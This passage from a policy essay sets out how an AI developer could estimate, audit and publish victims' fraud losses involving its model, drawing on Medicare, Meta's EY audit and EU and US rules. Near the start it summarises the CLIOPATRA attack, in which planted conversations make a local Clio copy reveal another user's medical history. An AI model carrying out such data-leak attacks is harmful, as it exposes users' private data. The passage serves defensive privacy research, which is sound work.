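Removing names from summaries doesn't guarantee privacy. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio by planting conversations that caused it to reveal details from another user's conversation. They recovered the medical history in up to 65% of the artificial medical chats they targeted. Anthropic considers such an attack impractical against its live system, because it announces which weeks it sampled only after a study is over. Privacy researchers at Imperial College London also spent two weeks trying to identify users from data Anthropic planned to release, and failed. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances may know enough about a study to plant conversations, and that only a formal guarantee would be enough.

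*Urania* (2025) offers such a guarantee for summaries of chatbot use. It uses differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the published result would be almost as likely if any one person's data were missing. The noise can obscure useful information in detailed summaries, but it has little effect on a fraud total. One account can change the estimate in the example by at most about 2,000, so the developer could add noise of roughly that size to the total of 20,000. This 10% error is small compared with the other uncertainties.

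Privacy rules can also hide ordinary mistakes. In a 2026 pilot, three outside research groups wrote questions that Claude answered about roughly 250,000 conversations each. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that badly worded questions put conversations in misleading categories, and that these errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the original conversations. The groups had first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but some that worked there failed on conversations with Claude. A developer could test its fraud question for false alarms on WildChat, but would need conversations from known scammers to see what the question misses.

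### Counting the people each account reached

Next, the model lists the different people whom each of the 301 fraudulent accounts discussed or wrote to. Reviewers check 100 of these lists, spending an hour on each. The lists average 40 people per account, but scammers don't paste every conversation into a chatbot. A messaging service can identify 60 of the scammers and finds that they contacted 25% more people than appear in the logs, so the developer raises the average to 50.

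If one of the 301 accounts had written a text message that went to 100,000 phones, that account alone would raise this average by more than 300 people. A mean far above the median would reveal such an outlier. The developer should then estimate bulk messages separately, since a much smaller share of their recipients will pay.

### Tracing accounts to payments

The developer now randomly picks 180 accounts to trace, 120 with high scores and 60 with medium scores, which matches the estimated two-to-one ratio between those groups. The developer has only one low-score account, too few to show how much such accounts take, so it assumes they take as much as the rest.

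The model searches the 180 accounts' conversations for bank accounts, cryptocurrency wallets, phone numbers and usernames. A reviewer spends 20 minutes on each account confirming that these belong to the scammer, because otherwise the developer might report a victim's bank account as a criminal's. The review finds usable identifiers for 120 accounts.

For the other 60, someone could pose as a victim while the scam is still running and ask where to send the money. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) models using AI agents as decoys to disrupt scams, and these agents could also collect payment details for measurement.

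Banks and exchanges then look up payments to the scammers' accounts and wallets. This can reveal victims who never complained, but it may also count money from frauds that didn't involve the model, because gangs reuse accounts. If the developer has only a phone number or username, a messaging service can find the people that scammer contacted and compare them with a bank's fraud file through private set intersection, though this will miss victims who didn't report the fraud.

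The partners spend two hours on each of the 120 accounts, or 240 hours in total, and find 30 victims who lost $120,000 between them. The accounts had reached 6,000 people, so the conversion rate is 0.5% and the average loss is $4,000 per victim. To test the partners' coverage, the developer could include identifiers from 20 closed cases in which police already know the losses. If the partners find only half of that money, they are probably also missing a lot of the losses from the 120 accounts.

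### Legal grounds for sharing identifiers

AI developers already share information about suspected fraudsters. After its Cambodian investigation, for example, OpenAI passed "threat signals" to other companies and the authorities. But measuring losses also requires banks to send information back, and data that companies may lawfully use to stop a fraud isn't necessarily available for estimating the losses.

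In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation recognises fraud prevention as a legitimate interest. A company relying on this must show that it needs to share the data and that the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh its own. The regulation generally allows companies to reuse data for statistics if they add safeguards. A list of suspected scammers may count as data about criminal offences, which private companies can process only where the law authorises it.

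In the United States, section 314(b) of the Patriot Act protects financial institutions that share information with one another about suspected money laundering. An AI developer isn't a financial institution, so it can't rely on that protection.

The safest arrangement is probably for a bank or public agency to do the matching and return only totals. The developer needs the number of victims, the total they lost and the number in each band of losses, but not their names. The bank or agency could refuse to report on any group smaller than, say, 20 accounts, so that nobody could use a request to find out about one person.

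### From 120 accounts to $20 million

The traced accounts took $1,000 each on average, and multiplying that by 20,000 accounts gives $20 million. The number of people reached cancels out, so if each account actually reached 100 people instead of 50, the conversion rate would be 0.25% and the total would be the same. The developer still needs the number of people reached to update the estimate in a month when it can't trace payments.

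The total could be wrong for four main reasons:

- **Fraudulent accounts.** The developer may have missed low-score accounts or mislabelled ambiguous ones.
- **Untraced accounts.** If the 60 accounts without usable identifiers took nothing, the total would be $13 million. If they took $3,000 each, it would be $33 million.
- **Large losses.** If one of the 30 victims lost $60,000, that person accounts for half the estimate.
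- **Partners' records.** Banks may miss payments made abroad or in cash, or include payments from unrelated frauds.

Suppose each of these could make the total wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If the errors are independent, they combine to a factor of four, so the range is $5 million to $80 million.

The developer should also compare its estimate with total reported losses. Its figure of $240 million a year is about 1% of the $20.9 billion in losses that people and businesses reported to the FBI in 2025. That is plausible for one widely used model, although the FBI's total leaves out unreported losses and most foreign victims. An estimate of $20 billion a year would have suggested a mistake.

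### The caused loss and the published figure

The developer assumes that fraudsters took between 1.1 and 1.5 times as much with its model as they would have taken if only other companies' models had been available. The caused share is then between 9% and 33%, or $1.8 million to $6.7 million of the central estimate of $20 million. Across the whole range of involved losses, the caused loss could be as low as $0.5 million or as high as $27 million.

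These ratios are the least certain numbers in the example, and a ratio taken from an experiment on a related question could easily be misleading. Using the ratio of 2.6 from Gressel and colleagues' romance-scam experiment would raise the caused loss to about $12 million, but that experiment compared a model with a newly trained person, and the developer needs to compare its model with another model.

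Some evidence suggests that scammers have alternatives. EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026) describes a preprint by Francis, Bright and Gallacher, who had 19 models attempt simulated romance scams. In 21 of the 190 trials, the model got as far as emailing a request for a bank transfer, and all 21 used open-source models. If closed models are worse at running such scams alone, an automated scammer may lose little when cut off from one, though a person who uses one mainly to translate could lose more.

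The ratio probably also depends on who uses the model. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) measures how much useful information models give to someone planning to run a romance scam, steal an identity or impersonate a chief executive. The UK's AI Security Institute ran these tests for people without technical skills, skilled individuals and organised groups. The scores can't be converted into money, but a developer could estimate a separate ratio for each of these three types of user, since a beginner may gain more from a model than a scam compound with trained staff does.

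The developer can test its assumption by comparing the traced scammers' takings before and after a ban, allowing for any change among similar scammers it hasn't banned. If the ratio is 1.5, their takings should fall by a third. A fall of two-thirds would mean the ratio is closer to 3. The comparison takes little reviewer time because the partners already have the identifiers.

The published statement could read:

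> Fraudsters used the developer's models to help deceive people they first contacted in March 2026. Those people lost about $20 million by the end of September, with a plausible range of $5 million to $80 million. They would have avoided losing between $1.8 million and $6.7 million of that $20 million if the developer's models had been unavailable but other companies' models had still been available.

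The developer should add that it traced $120,000 to 30 victims, and list the traffic it couldn't examine, such as business accounts whose conversations it doesn't keep. It can leave out details that would help scammers. In its pilot, Anthropic released most of the categories that described misuse, but withheld those that explained how users got around its safeguards. The developer should publish a revised total six months later. A large increase would mean it had stopped counting payments too early.

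### The closest published attempts

No AI developer seems to have published an estimate like this. OpenAI came closest when it estimated that one dating scam was defrauding hundreds of Indonesian men a month. That estimate, which Sophia (2026) reported for Reuters, relies on the scam's messages and doesn't show how many other scams were using ChatGPT.

Anthropic's pilot used a random sample from a defined period, which OpenAI's estimate lacks. But the research groups were studying work, emotions and productivity, not fraud, and the sample excluded business customers. Tamkin and colleagues also acknowledge that Clio can't show what people do after a conversation ends. The pilot's methods could help a developer estimate how many accounts are fraudulent, but not how much money the fraudsters took.

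Murray and colleagues extend their estimates to financial harm in their nine models of cyberattacks, but they start from expert judgement instead of logs. Their experts looked at AI systems' scores on two sets of security tests and estimated how systems with those scores would change each factor in the model. Language models made the same estimates, with instructions in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* to avoid words such as "roughly" and a warning that they had been overconfident in the past.

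An AI developer's own counts of accounts and attempted attacks could replace some of the judgements on which the experts disagreed most. The developer would still need experts to estimate what it can't observe, and they can disagree widely about AI's effect on even a single step. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) found such disagreement in experts' estimates of how likely an attacker was to create working malware.

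### Rare harm and harm without a price

Most of the procedure also works for intrusions into computer systems. The developer would look for internet addresses, domain names and copies of malware instead of wallets, and would work with companies that investigate break-ins. It could report how many organisations attackers broke into, how many people's records they stole and how many days of disruption they caused, without adding these figures together or putting a price on them. As with large fraud campaigns, it should trace every large intrusion and sample the rest.

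Sampling fails when misuse is extremely rare. If 10 of the 100 million accounts were seeking help with a biological weapon, a random sample of 72,000 would have less than a 1% chance of including any of them. Clio's groupings don't help either, since Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

The developer has to screen all its traffic instead and investigate every serious alert. It can estimate what the screening misses by having its own testers pose as dangerous users. If the system catches 40 of 50 testers and 8 real dangerous users, the true number of dangerous users is probably around 10. Chance alone gives a range of about 4 to 20, and real dangerous users may hide better than testers.

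An exact count of attempts wouldn't measure harm. According to WDBO, an American radio station, Anthropic said that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. A hundred attempts with such a model might matter less than one with a much stronger model. To calculate expected deaths, the developer would have to multiply the number of attempts by the chance that the model's help leads to an attack and by the number of people the attack would kill. Nobody has data on either of the last two, so a precise result would be misleading. The developer can publish the number of attempts, what the model provided and what investigators learned about each user's abilities. It can present any estimate of deaths separately, as a scenario with its assumptions stated.

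Reports from outside the company can reveal harm that the developer never sees. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose a reporting system like those for medicines and transport. Reports of narrowly defined severe events would be compulsory, and reports of lesser ones would be voluntary. They warn that a vague or very broad duty to report could discourage companies or flood the system with poor data. Like a complaint database, such a system would miss unreported events and couldn't measure how common misuse is.

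For weapons, near misses would be especially informative, because the alternative is to learn only from completed attacks. Suppose a laboratory supplier refuses a suspicious order from someone who planned it with a chatbot. The supplier could report the order, but neither it nor the chatbot's developer would know that the two were connected unless investigators examined the buyer's devices or asked the developer to search its logs.

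## Making the estimate checkable by outsiders

The developer in the worked example has good reasons to prefer a figure below $20 million. Rhode Island's suit against Meta quotes the company's own projection of its revenue from prohibited advertising, and a published estimate of victims' losses would be even easier to quote. Publishing a figure that is too low carries little risk, because only the developer has the logs that could disprove it. A developer that looks hard for fraud will also find more than a careless competitor, so the first company to publish an honest estimate may look like the worst offender.

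The developer could get a lower figure without lying. The table applies four choices to the example, one after another, and the last two use invented percentages.

| Choice | Estimated monthly loss |
|---|---|
| Original method | $20 million |
| Treat the one fraudulent low-score account as a fluke | $18 million |
| Assume the accounts that partners couldn't trace took nothing | $12 million |
| Stop counting payments in June instead of September, which misses a fifth of the money | $9.6 million |
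| Drop the quarter of accounts on which the reviewers first disagreed | $7.2 million |

A developer could defend each of these choices, but together they cut the estimated loss by almost two-thirds. To trust the result, an outsider needs evidence that the developer drew its sample at random, labelled it correctly, left nothing out and did the arithmetic properly.

### Fixing the method and the sample in advance

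The simplest way for the developer to avoid picking methods that give a convenient answer is to choose them before seeing any results. Medical researchers do this when they register a trial. The developer would file its definition of the loss, the traffic it can't examine, the sample sizes, the last date for counting payments, the treatment of ambiguous accounts and the formula for the total. If it later finds a mistake in the plan, it can publish the result under both the old method and the new one.

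Publishing some parts of the plan, such as the labelling guide, would help scammers avoid detection. The developer can keep these parts private and publish a cryptographic hash of them instead. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same code. An auditor who later receives the guide can recalculate the hash and compare it with the published one to confirm that the developer hasn't changed the guide since.

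The same technique can prove that the developer didn't choose its own sample:

1. The developer lists every account active in March with its risk group, adds a secret random number to each entry, and publishes a hash of the whole list.
2. It announces that a public random number, due at a stated time the next day, will determine the sample. The US standards institute NIST, for example, publishes one every minute.
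3. A published program uses that number to pick the accounts.
4. The auditor runs the program again and checks that it picks the same accounts from the same list.

Without the secret numbers, outsiders could guess account names and test them against the hash, as they can with scrambled phone numbers. The order of the steps matters because a developer that picked its own random number could try several. In the example, one fraudulent account in a sample of 50,000 low-score accounts represented almost 2,000 others. If samples of that size contain one such account on average, 37% of them will contain none. A developer that secretly drew three samples would have a 75% chance of getting at least one with no fraud among the low-score accounts.

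A Merkle tree lets the developer prove to an auditor that any one account was on the list without showing all 100 million entries. The developer hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single code remains, which it publishes. The proof for each account requires revealing about 27 intermediate codes, which disclose nothing about other users.

A hash shows only that the list hasn't changed since the developer published it. The list may have been incomplete from the start, so the auditor should open some accounts in secret and later ask for proof that each was on it. If the developer had left out a random 5% of accounts, 60 test accounts would have a 95% chance of exposing this. Omissions are more likely to involve a particular kind of account, such as those the developer has banned or those that reach the model through a reseller, so the auditor needs test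 accounts of each kind.

### Checking the labels

Outside reviewers can relabel part of the sample without seeing the developer's labels. They should receive accounts the developer cleared as well as those it called fraudulent, in random order. If they saw only the accounts called fraudulent, they could find false alarms but not missed fraud, so their corrections could only lower the estimate.

Some labels affect the estimate much more than others. If outside reviewers decided that the developer had wrongly cleared one low-score account, the estimate would rise from about 20,000 fraudulent accounts to 22,000, whereas one wrongly cleared high-score account would add only 50. The reviewers should therefore relabel all the low-score accounts that the developer's language model marked for review, and a random sample of the rest.

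That still leaves the 71,100 accounts that the model didn't mark and nobody read. The auditor could run a second model, with its own instructions, over the whole sample and have people read only the accounts on which the two models disagree. At the cost assumed earlier, the computing would come to about $1,050. But the two models may miss the same scams.

The auditor can plant cases to measure how much fraud both models miss. Its staff could run imitation scams, writing to one another instead of to real targets. A random sample of 72,000 accounts out of 100 million would almost never include the accounts used in these scams, so someone has to add them to the sample before labelling and remove them from the totals afterwards. The people who label the accounts and tune the model mustn't know which ones are planted.

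The share of planted accounts the developer finds can be used to correct its total, as in its own test with known scammers, but a small test leaves that share uncertain. If the developer found 40 of 50 planted accounts, the 95% range for its detection rate would be about 66% to 90%. An estimate of 20,000 fraudulent accounts would then mean a true number between about 22,000 and 30,000, ignoring the sampling error in the 20,000.

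### Checking the total against victims' records

The arithmetic is the easiest part to check. If the developer publishes how many accounts are in each group, how many it sampled and how many of those it found to be fraudulent, anyone can recalculate the total. An auditor can rerun the developer's code on the original records to confirm those counts.

A separate estimate that starts from victims can reveal errors that these checks miss. Suppose banks record $1 billion of scam losses in a month. A regulator picks 400 of those cases at random, collects the scammers' messages with the victims' permission, and has the developer search its logs for them. The developer finds matches in 16 cases, which account for 4% of the money in the sample. That implies an involved loss of about $40 million, double the developer's own estimate of $20 million. If the losses were all of similar size, sampling error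 would put the figure between about $23 million and $65 million, so the developer's estimate would be hard to defend. The true loss is probably above $40 million, because the search misses messages that scammers rewrote and the bank records omit victims who never told their bank.

The developer has an incentive to search badly. The regulator can test for this by adding messages that its own staff wrote with the developer's model. If the search finds only half of those, the regulator should double the number of matches.

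### EY's assessment of Meta

Meta has already paid for an outside check of its sampling audits. It promised the check in August 2020 (Sarang, 2020, *Independent Audit of Community Standards Enforcement Report Metrics*) and chose the accounting firm EY in May 2021. EY examined Meta's internal controls and its calculation of the enforcement figures for the last quarter of 2021. It concluded that Meta's statements about both were "fairly stated, in all material respects" (Meta, 2022, *Report of Management on the Internal Controls Over the Calculation and Reporting*).

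The controls mainly protected against errors in handling data. Meta (2022) describes calculating each figure at least twice, with separate programs, and investigating any difference above 0.1%. The company also restricted who could change the systems and looked for the cause of any large movement in the figures.

EY gave no opinion on whether Meta's reviewers had labelled content correctly. Meta estimated that hate speech received 0.02–0.03% of views on Facebook. If its reviewers had missed half of the hate speech in the sample, the true share would have been about twice as high, and EY's opinion would still have been correct. EY also warned that different but acceptable ways of measuring could give materially different results. Its examination did not cover Meta's written description of its methods. According to that description, at least two people labelled every sampled item, and the samples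 came from parts of the services that received more than 90% of views.

The assessment covered 14 kinds of violation, but not fraud. The closest were fake accounts and spam. Meta acted against 1.2 billion pieces of spam on Facebook that quarter but published no estimate of how common spam was, so EY had no spam prevalence figure to check.

### Audits and data access in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to have an independent auditor check each year whether they have met their duties under the act. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result, and no one can audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. The first audit reports came out in late 2024.

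One of those duties is to assess systemic risks, including the spread of illegal content such as fraud. But the act doesn't require the company to estimate how common scams are or how much money victims lose. An auditor therefore doesn't have to check any figures on fraud to confirm that a platform assessed the risk.

Since October 2025, the act has also let researchers approved by a national regulator request a platform's internal data to study systemic risks in the EU. They could in principle ask for a random sample of advertisements, including those the platform removed, and estimate the prevalence of scams themselves. The platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security.

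Researchers have had difficulty getting even public data, which the Digital Services Act covers separately. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to request this data. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. The act also gives researchers no right to banks' records, so it can help them measure how many people see scams but not how much money those people lose.

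### Medicare's yearly sample

The longest-running of these precedents is an audit of payments rather than online content. Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older and disabled people, pays most doctors' and hospitals' claims without examining the patient's records. Each year CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, draws a random sample of claims, asks the doctors and hospitals for the records, and has specialists decide whether Medicare should have paid.

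CMS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that an estimated 6.55% of Medicare fee-for-service payments, or $28.83 billion, were improper in fiscal year 2025, down from 7.66% a year earlier. CMS's *Improper Payment Rates and Additional Data* gives a 95% range of 5.9% to 7.2%. CMS's *2025 Medicare Fee-for-Service Supplemental Improper Payment Data* (2025) describes the 37,651 claims used for the estimate, which accounted for about $282 million of the $440 billion Medicare paid. CMS samples some kinds of claims more heavily and then uses a ratio estimator. An AI developer could do the same with its risk groups.

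The contractors that pay the claims learn which ones CMS will check only after a waiting period, when they have already processed and paid them, according to a Medicare manual reproduced by AAPC, a professional association for medical coders. This prevents them from taking more care over the sample than over other claims. An AI developer could copy the rule by announcing the sampled month only after it has ended.

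CMS also publishes how many claims it leaves out of the rate. It drew about 49,000 claims and excluded 11,410, for reasons such as a contractor returning the claim to the hospital or settling it too late. Almost all of the excluded claims came from hospitals and other institutions. Readers therefore know that 23% of the sample is missing, although they can't tell whether those claims contained more errors.

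CMS stresses that its error rate does not measure fraud. Most improper payments in its programmes are cases where the records were too incomplete for a reviewer to decide whether the payment was proper. A fraudster who forges complete records for a treatment that never happened could pass the review, so some of the 93.45% that CMS counts as correct may be fraudulent. The audit is therefore much better evidence about paperwork than about fraud. An AI developer's audit would have the same weakness if its reviewers judged each conversation by whether it looked legitimate.

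CMS has nevertheless reported embarrassing estimates, with improper payment rates of 12.09% for 2015 and 11.00% for 2016, above the legal limit of 10%. The health department's inspector general also audits the department's reporting of improper payments each year, and HHS OIG's *Department of Health and Human Services Met Many Requirements* concluded that the department did not fully comply with the law in 2025.

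Even with these checks, the government-wide estimate of $186 billion leaves out whole programmes whose agencies made no estimate, according to The Washington Times (2026). One is a welfare programme that spent about $16.5 billion in 2025. A careful audit of one programme can't make up for a missing estimate for another, just as an AI developer's audit of its chatbot would not cover business customers whose conversations it doesn't keep.

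### What AI rules require

None of the main AI laws or commitments appears to require an estimate of how often people misuse a model, or of what victims lose.

| Rule | Main requirements | Outside check | Estimate of misuse or losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports | None | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports | None | No |
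| Illinois's SB 315 | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports | Yearly audit from 2028 | No |
| EU AI Act | Risk assessment and incident reports for the most capable models | Outside model evaluations, under a voluntary code | No |
| White House accord | Internal controls, monitoring, board oversight | Independent audits | No |

The three state laws share a template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They mainly address catastrophes. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition includes theft by false pretences only when a model commits it without meaningful human supervision. The fraud in the worked example costs victims $240 million a year through about 60,000 separate losses. Even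 at $5 billion a year, it would not count as a catastrophe, because no single incident would be large enough.

The Illinois audit will check whether the developer complies with the act and has adequate internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from relying on developers' own documents to independent verification. But an auditor can verify only what the law tells the developer to do, so a company that had never sampled its traffic for fraud could get a clean report.

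The EU comes closest to requiring an estimate. Its AI Act makes developers of the most capable general-purpose models assess systemic risks and report serious incidents. Developers that follow the voluntary code for complying with the Act must also estimate the probability and severity of those risks. But the estimates can be qualitative, and the code concentrates on dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so a developer could follow it without knowing how many scammers use its model.

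According to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. It is voluntary, although the signatories reportedly called it "morally binding" (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). Basu summed up its terms for the companies as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). The accord's four layers are safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight.

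The six companies are due to hire their outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The White House could still ask them to accept a requirement for a yearly sampling audit of misuse. Congress could also add such a requirement to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft with a subtitle on transparency and independent verification.

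### Who should do the checking

An auditor hired by the developer can start quickly and work under a confidentiality agreement, and the large accounting firms have staff who know how to test records and controls. But an auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason not to press too hard. The Illinois law bars auditors from having a financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a software reseller, but the developer still chooses and pays them.

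An experiment in Gujarat, India, tested a way around this. Factories there hired their own auditors to measure pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly selected some factories for a different system. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. Under the old system, auditors had often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. Under the new one, they reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. The results may not carry over fully to AI companies, because fraud rates are harder to remeasure than chimney smoke. But a regulator could easily copy the rules on assignment and payment, with AI developers contributing to the fund.

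A regulator could check the estimate. Only a regulator can demand records and fine a company that withholds them. But it may lack staff who can work with an AI developer's logs, and a developer will be guarded with an agency that might use those logs to prosecute it.

Academics have less reason to please the company and more reason to publish what they find. In 2019 a group of outside academics assessed whether Meta's enforcement figures were meaningful, according to Meta's *Getting better at measurement*. EY never addressed that question, and academics are well suited to it. They are less suited to repeating the same audit every year, because journals seldom publish repeated audits. They also depend on the company for access unless the law guarantees it.

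A statistical agency has the most relevant experience, because it runs large surveys and protects confidential records. In the United States, the law generally forbids anyone to use data for enforcement if it was collected for official statistics, which might make developers more willing to cooperate. The agency could also combine several developers' records with banks' data and count each loss once. The main drawback is delay. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' latest fraud survey covers 2017, and an estimate of AI misuse that was nine years old would be useless.

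It would probably be best to divide the work. A statistical agency would write the method and produce the separate estimate from victims' records, and auditors assigned by a regulator would check each developer's sample and labels. Academics could review the method every few years. Until a law creates such a system, a developer can ask an outside body to choose its auditor and publish the contract.

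### Legal protection for honest estimates

Outside checks make it harder for a company to publish an estimate of victims' losses that is too low, but they don't give it a reason to publish any estimate. Estimating the losses also creates a document that plaintiffs could use against the company in court. Lawmakers could reduce this disincentive by barring plaintiffs from using the estimate as evidence.

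American law has long limited the use of road safety data in lawsuits. States must identify hazardous places to get federal money for safety improvements, and they feared that crash victims would use the lists against them. Congress therefore barred courts from admitting data that officials compile for this purpose. In *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003), the Supreme Court upheld the law but read it narrowly. The law protects records that an agency compiles for the safety programme, but the police must still hand over accident reports they collected for their own purposes.

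A similar rule for AI developers could protect the published total and the calculations behind it, while leaving victims free to obtain the scammer's conversations, the company's emails and its records of earlier warnings. California's AI law already has a milder protection. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those a developer makes in good faith and on reasonable grounds. This exemption helps a developer whose honest estimate turns out to be wrong, but not one whose estimate is correct and alarmingly high.

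The case against keeping these estimates out of court is that a company's knowledge of harm is often central to a lawsuit. If a developer estimates that its model is involved in $240 million of losses a year and then cancels a cheap safeguard, victims should be able to show that it knew. A broad rule would also encourage company lawyers to label every damaging document as part of an estimate. Much of what the public knows about scam advertising on Meta comes from internal documents that such a rule might have kept out of court.

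Protection may also be unnecessary. CMS publishes its error rate because the law requires it, and a law could require the same of AI developers. A developer would then have to make an estimate, and the checks described above would limit how much it could understate it. Protection would still give its staff less reason to slant their judgements, but the victims would be worse off.

A narrow, temporary protection seems justified while estimates are voluntary, because the current alternative is no estimates. It should cover only estimates that follow a method filed in advance and that an independent auditor has checked. It should end after perhaps three years, or as soon as estimates become compulsory. A developer should lose it for hiding data from the auditor or for failing to act on a serious problem that the estimate revealed.
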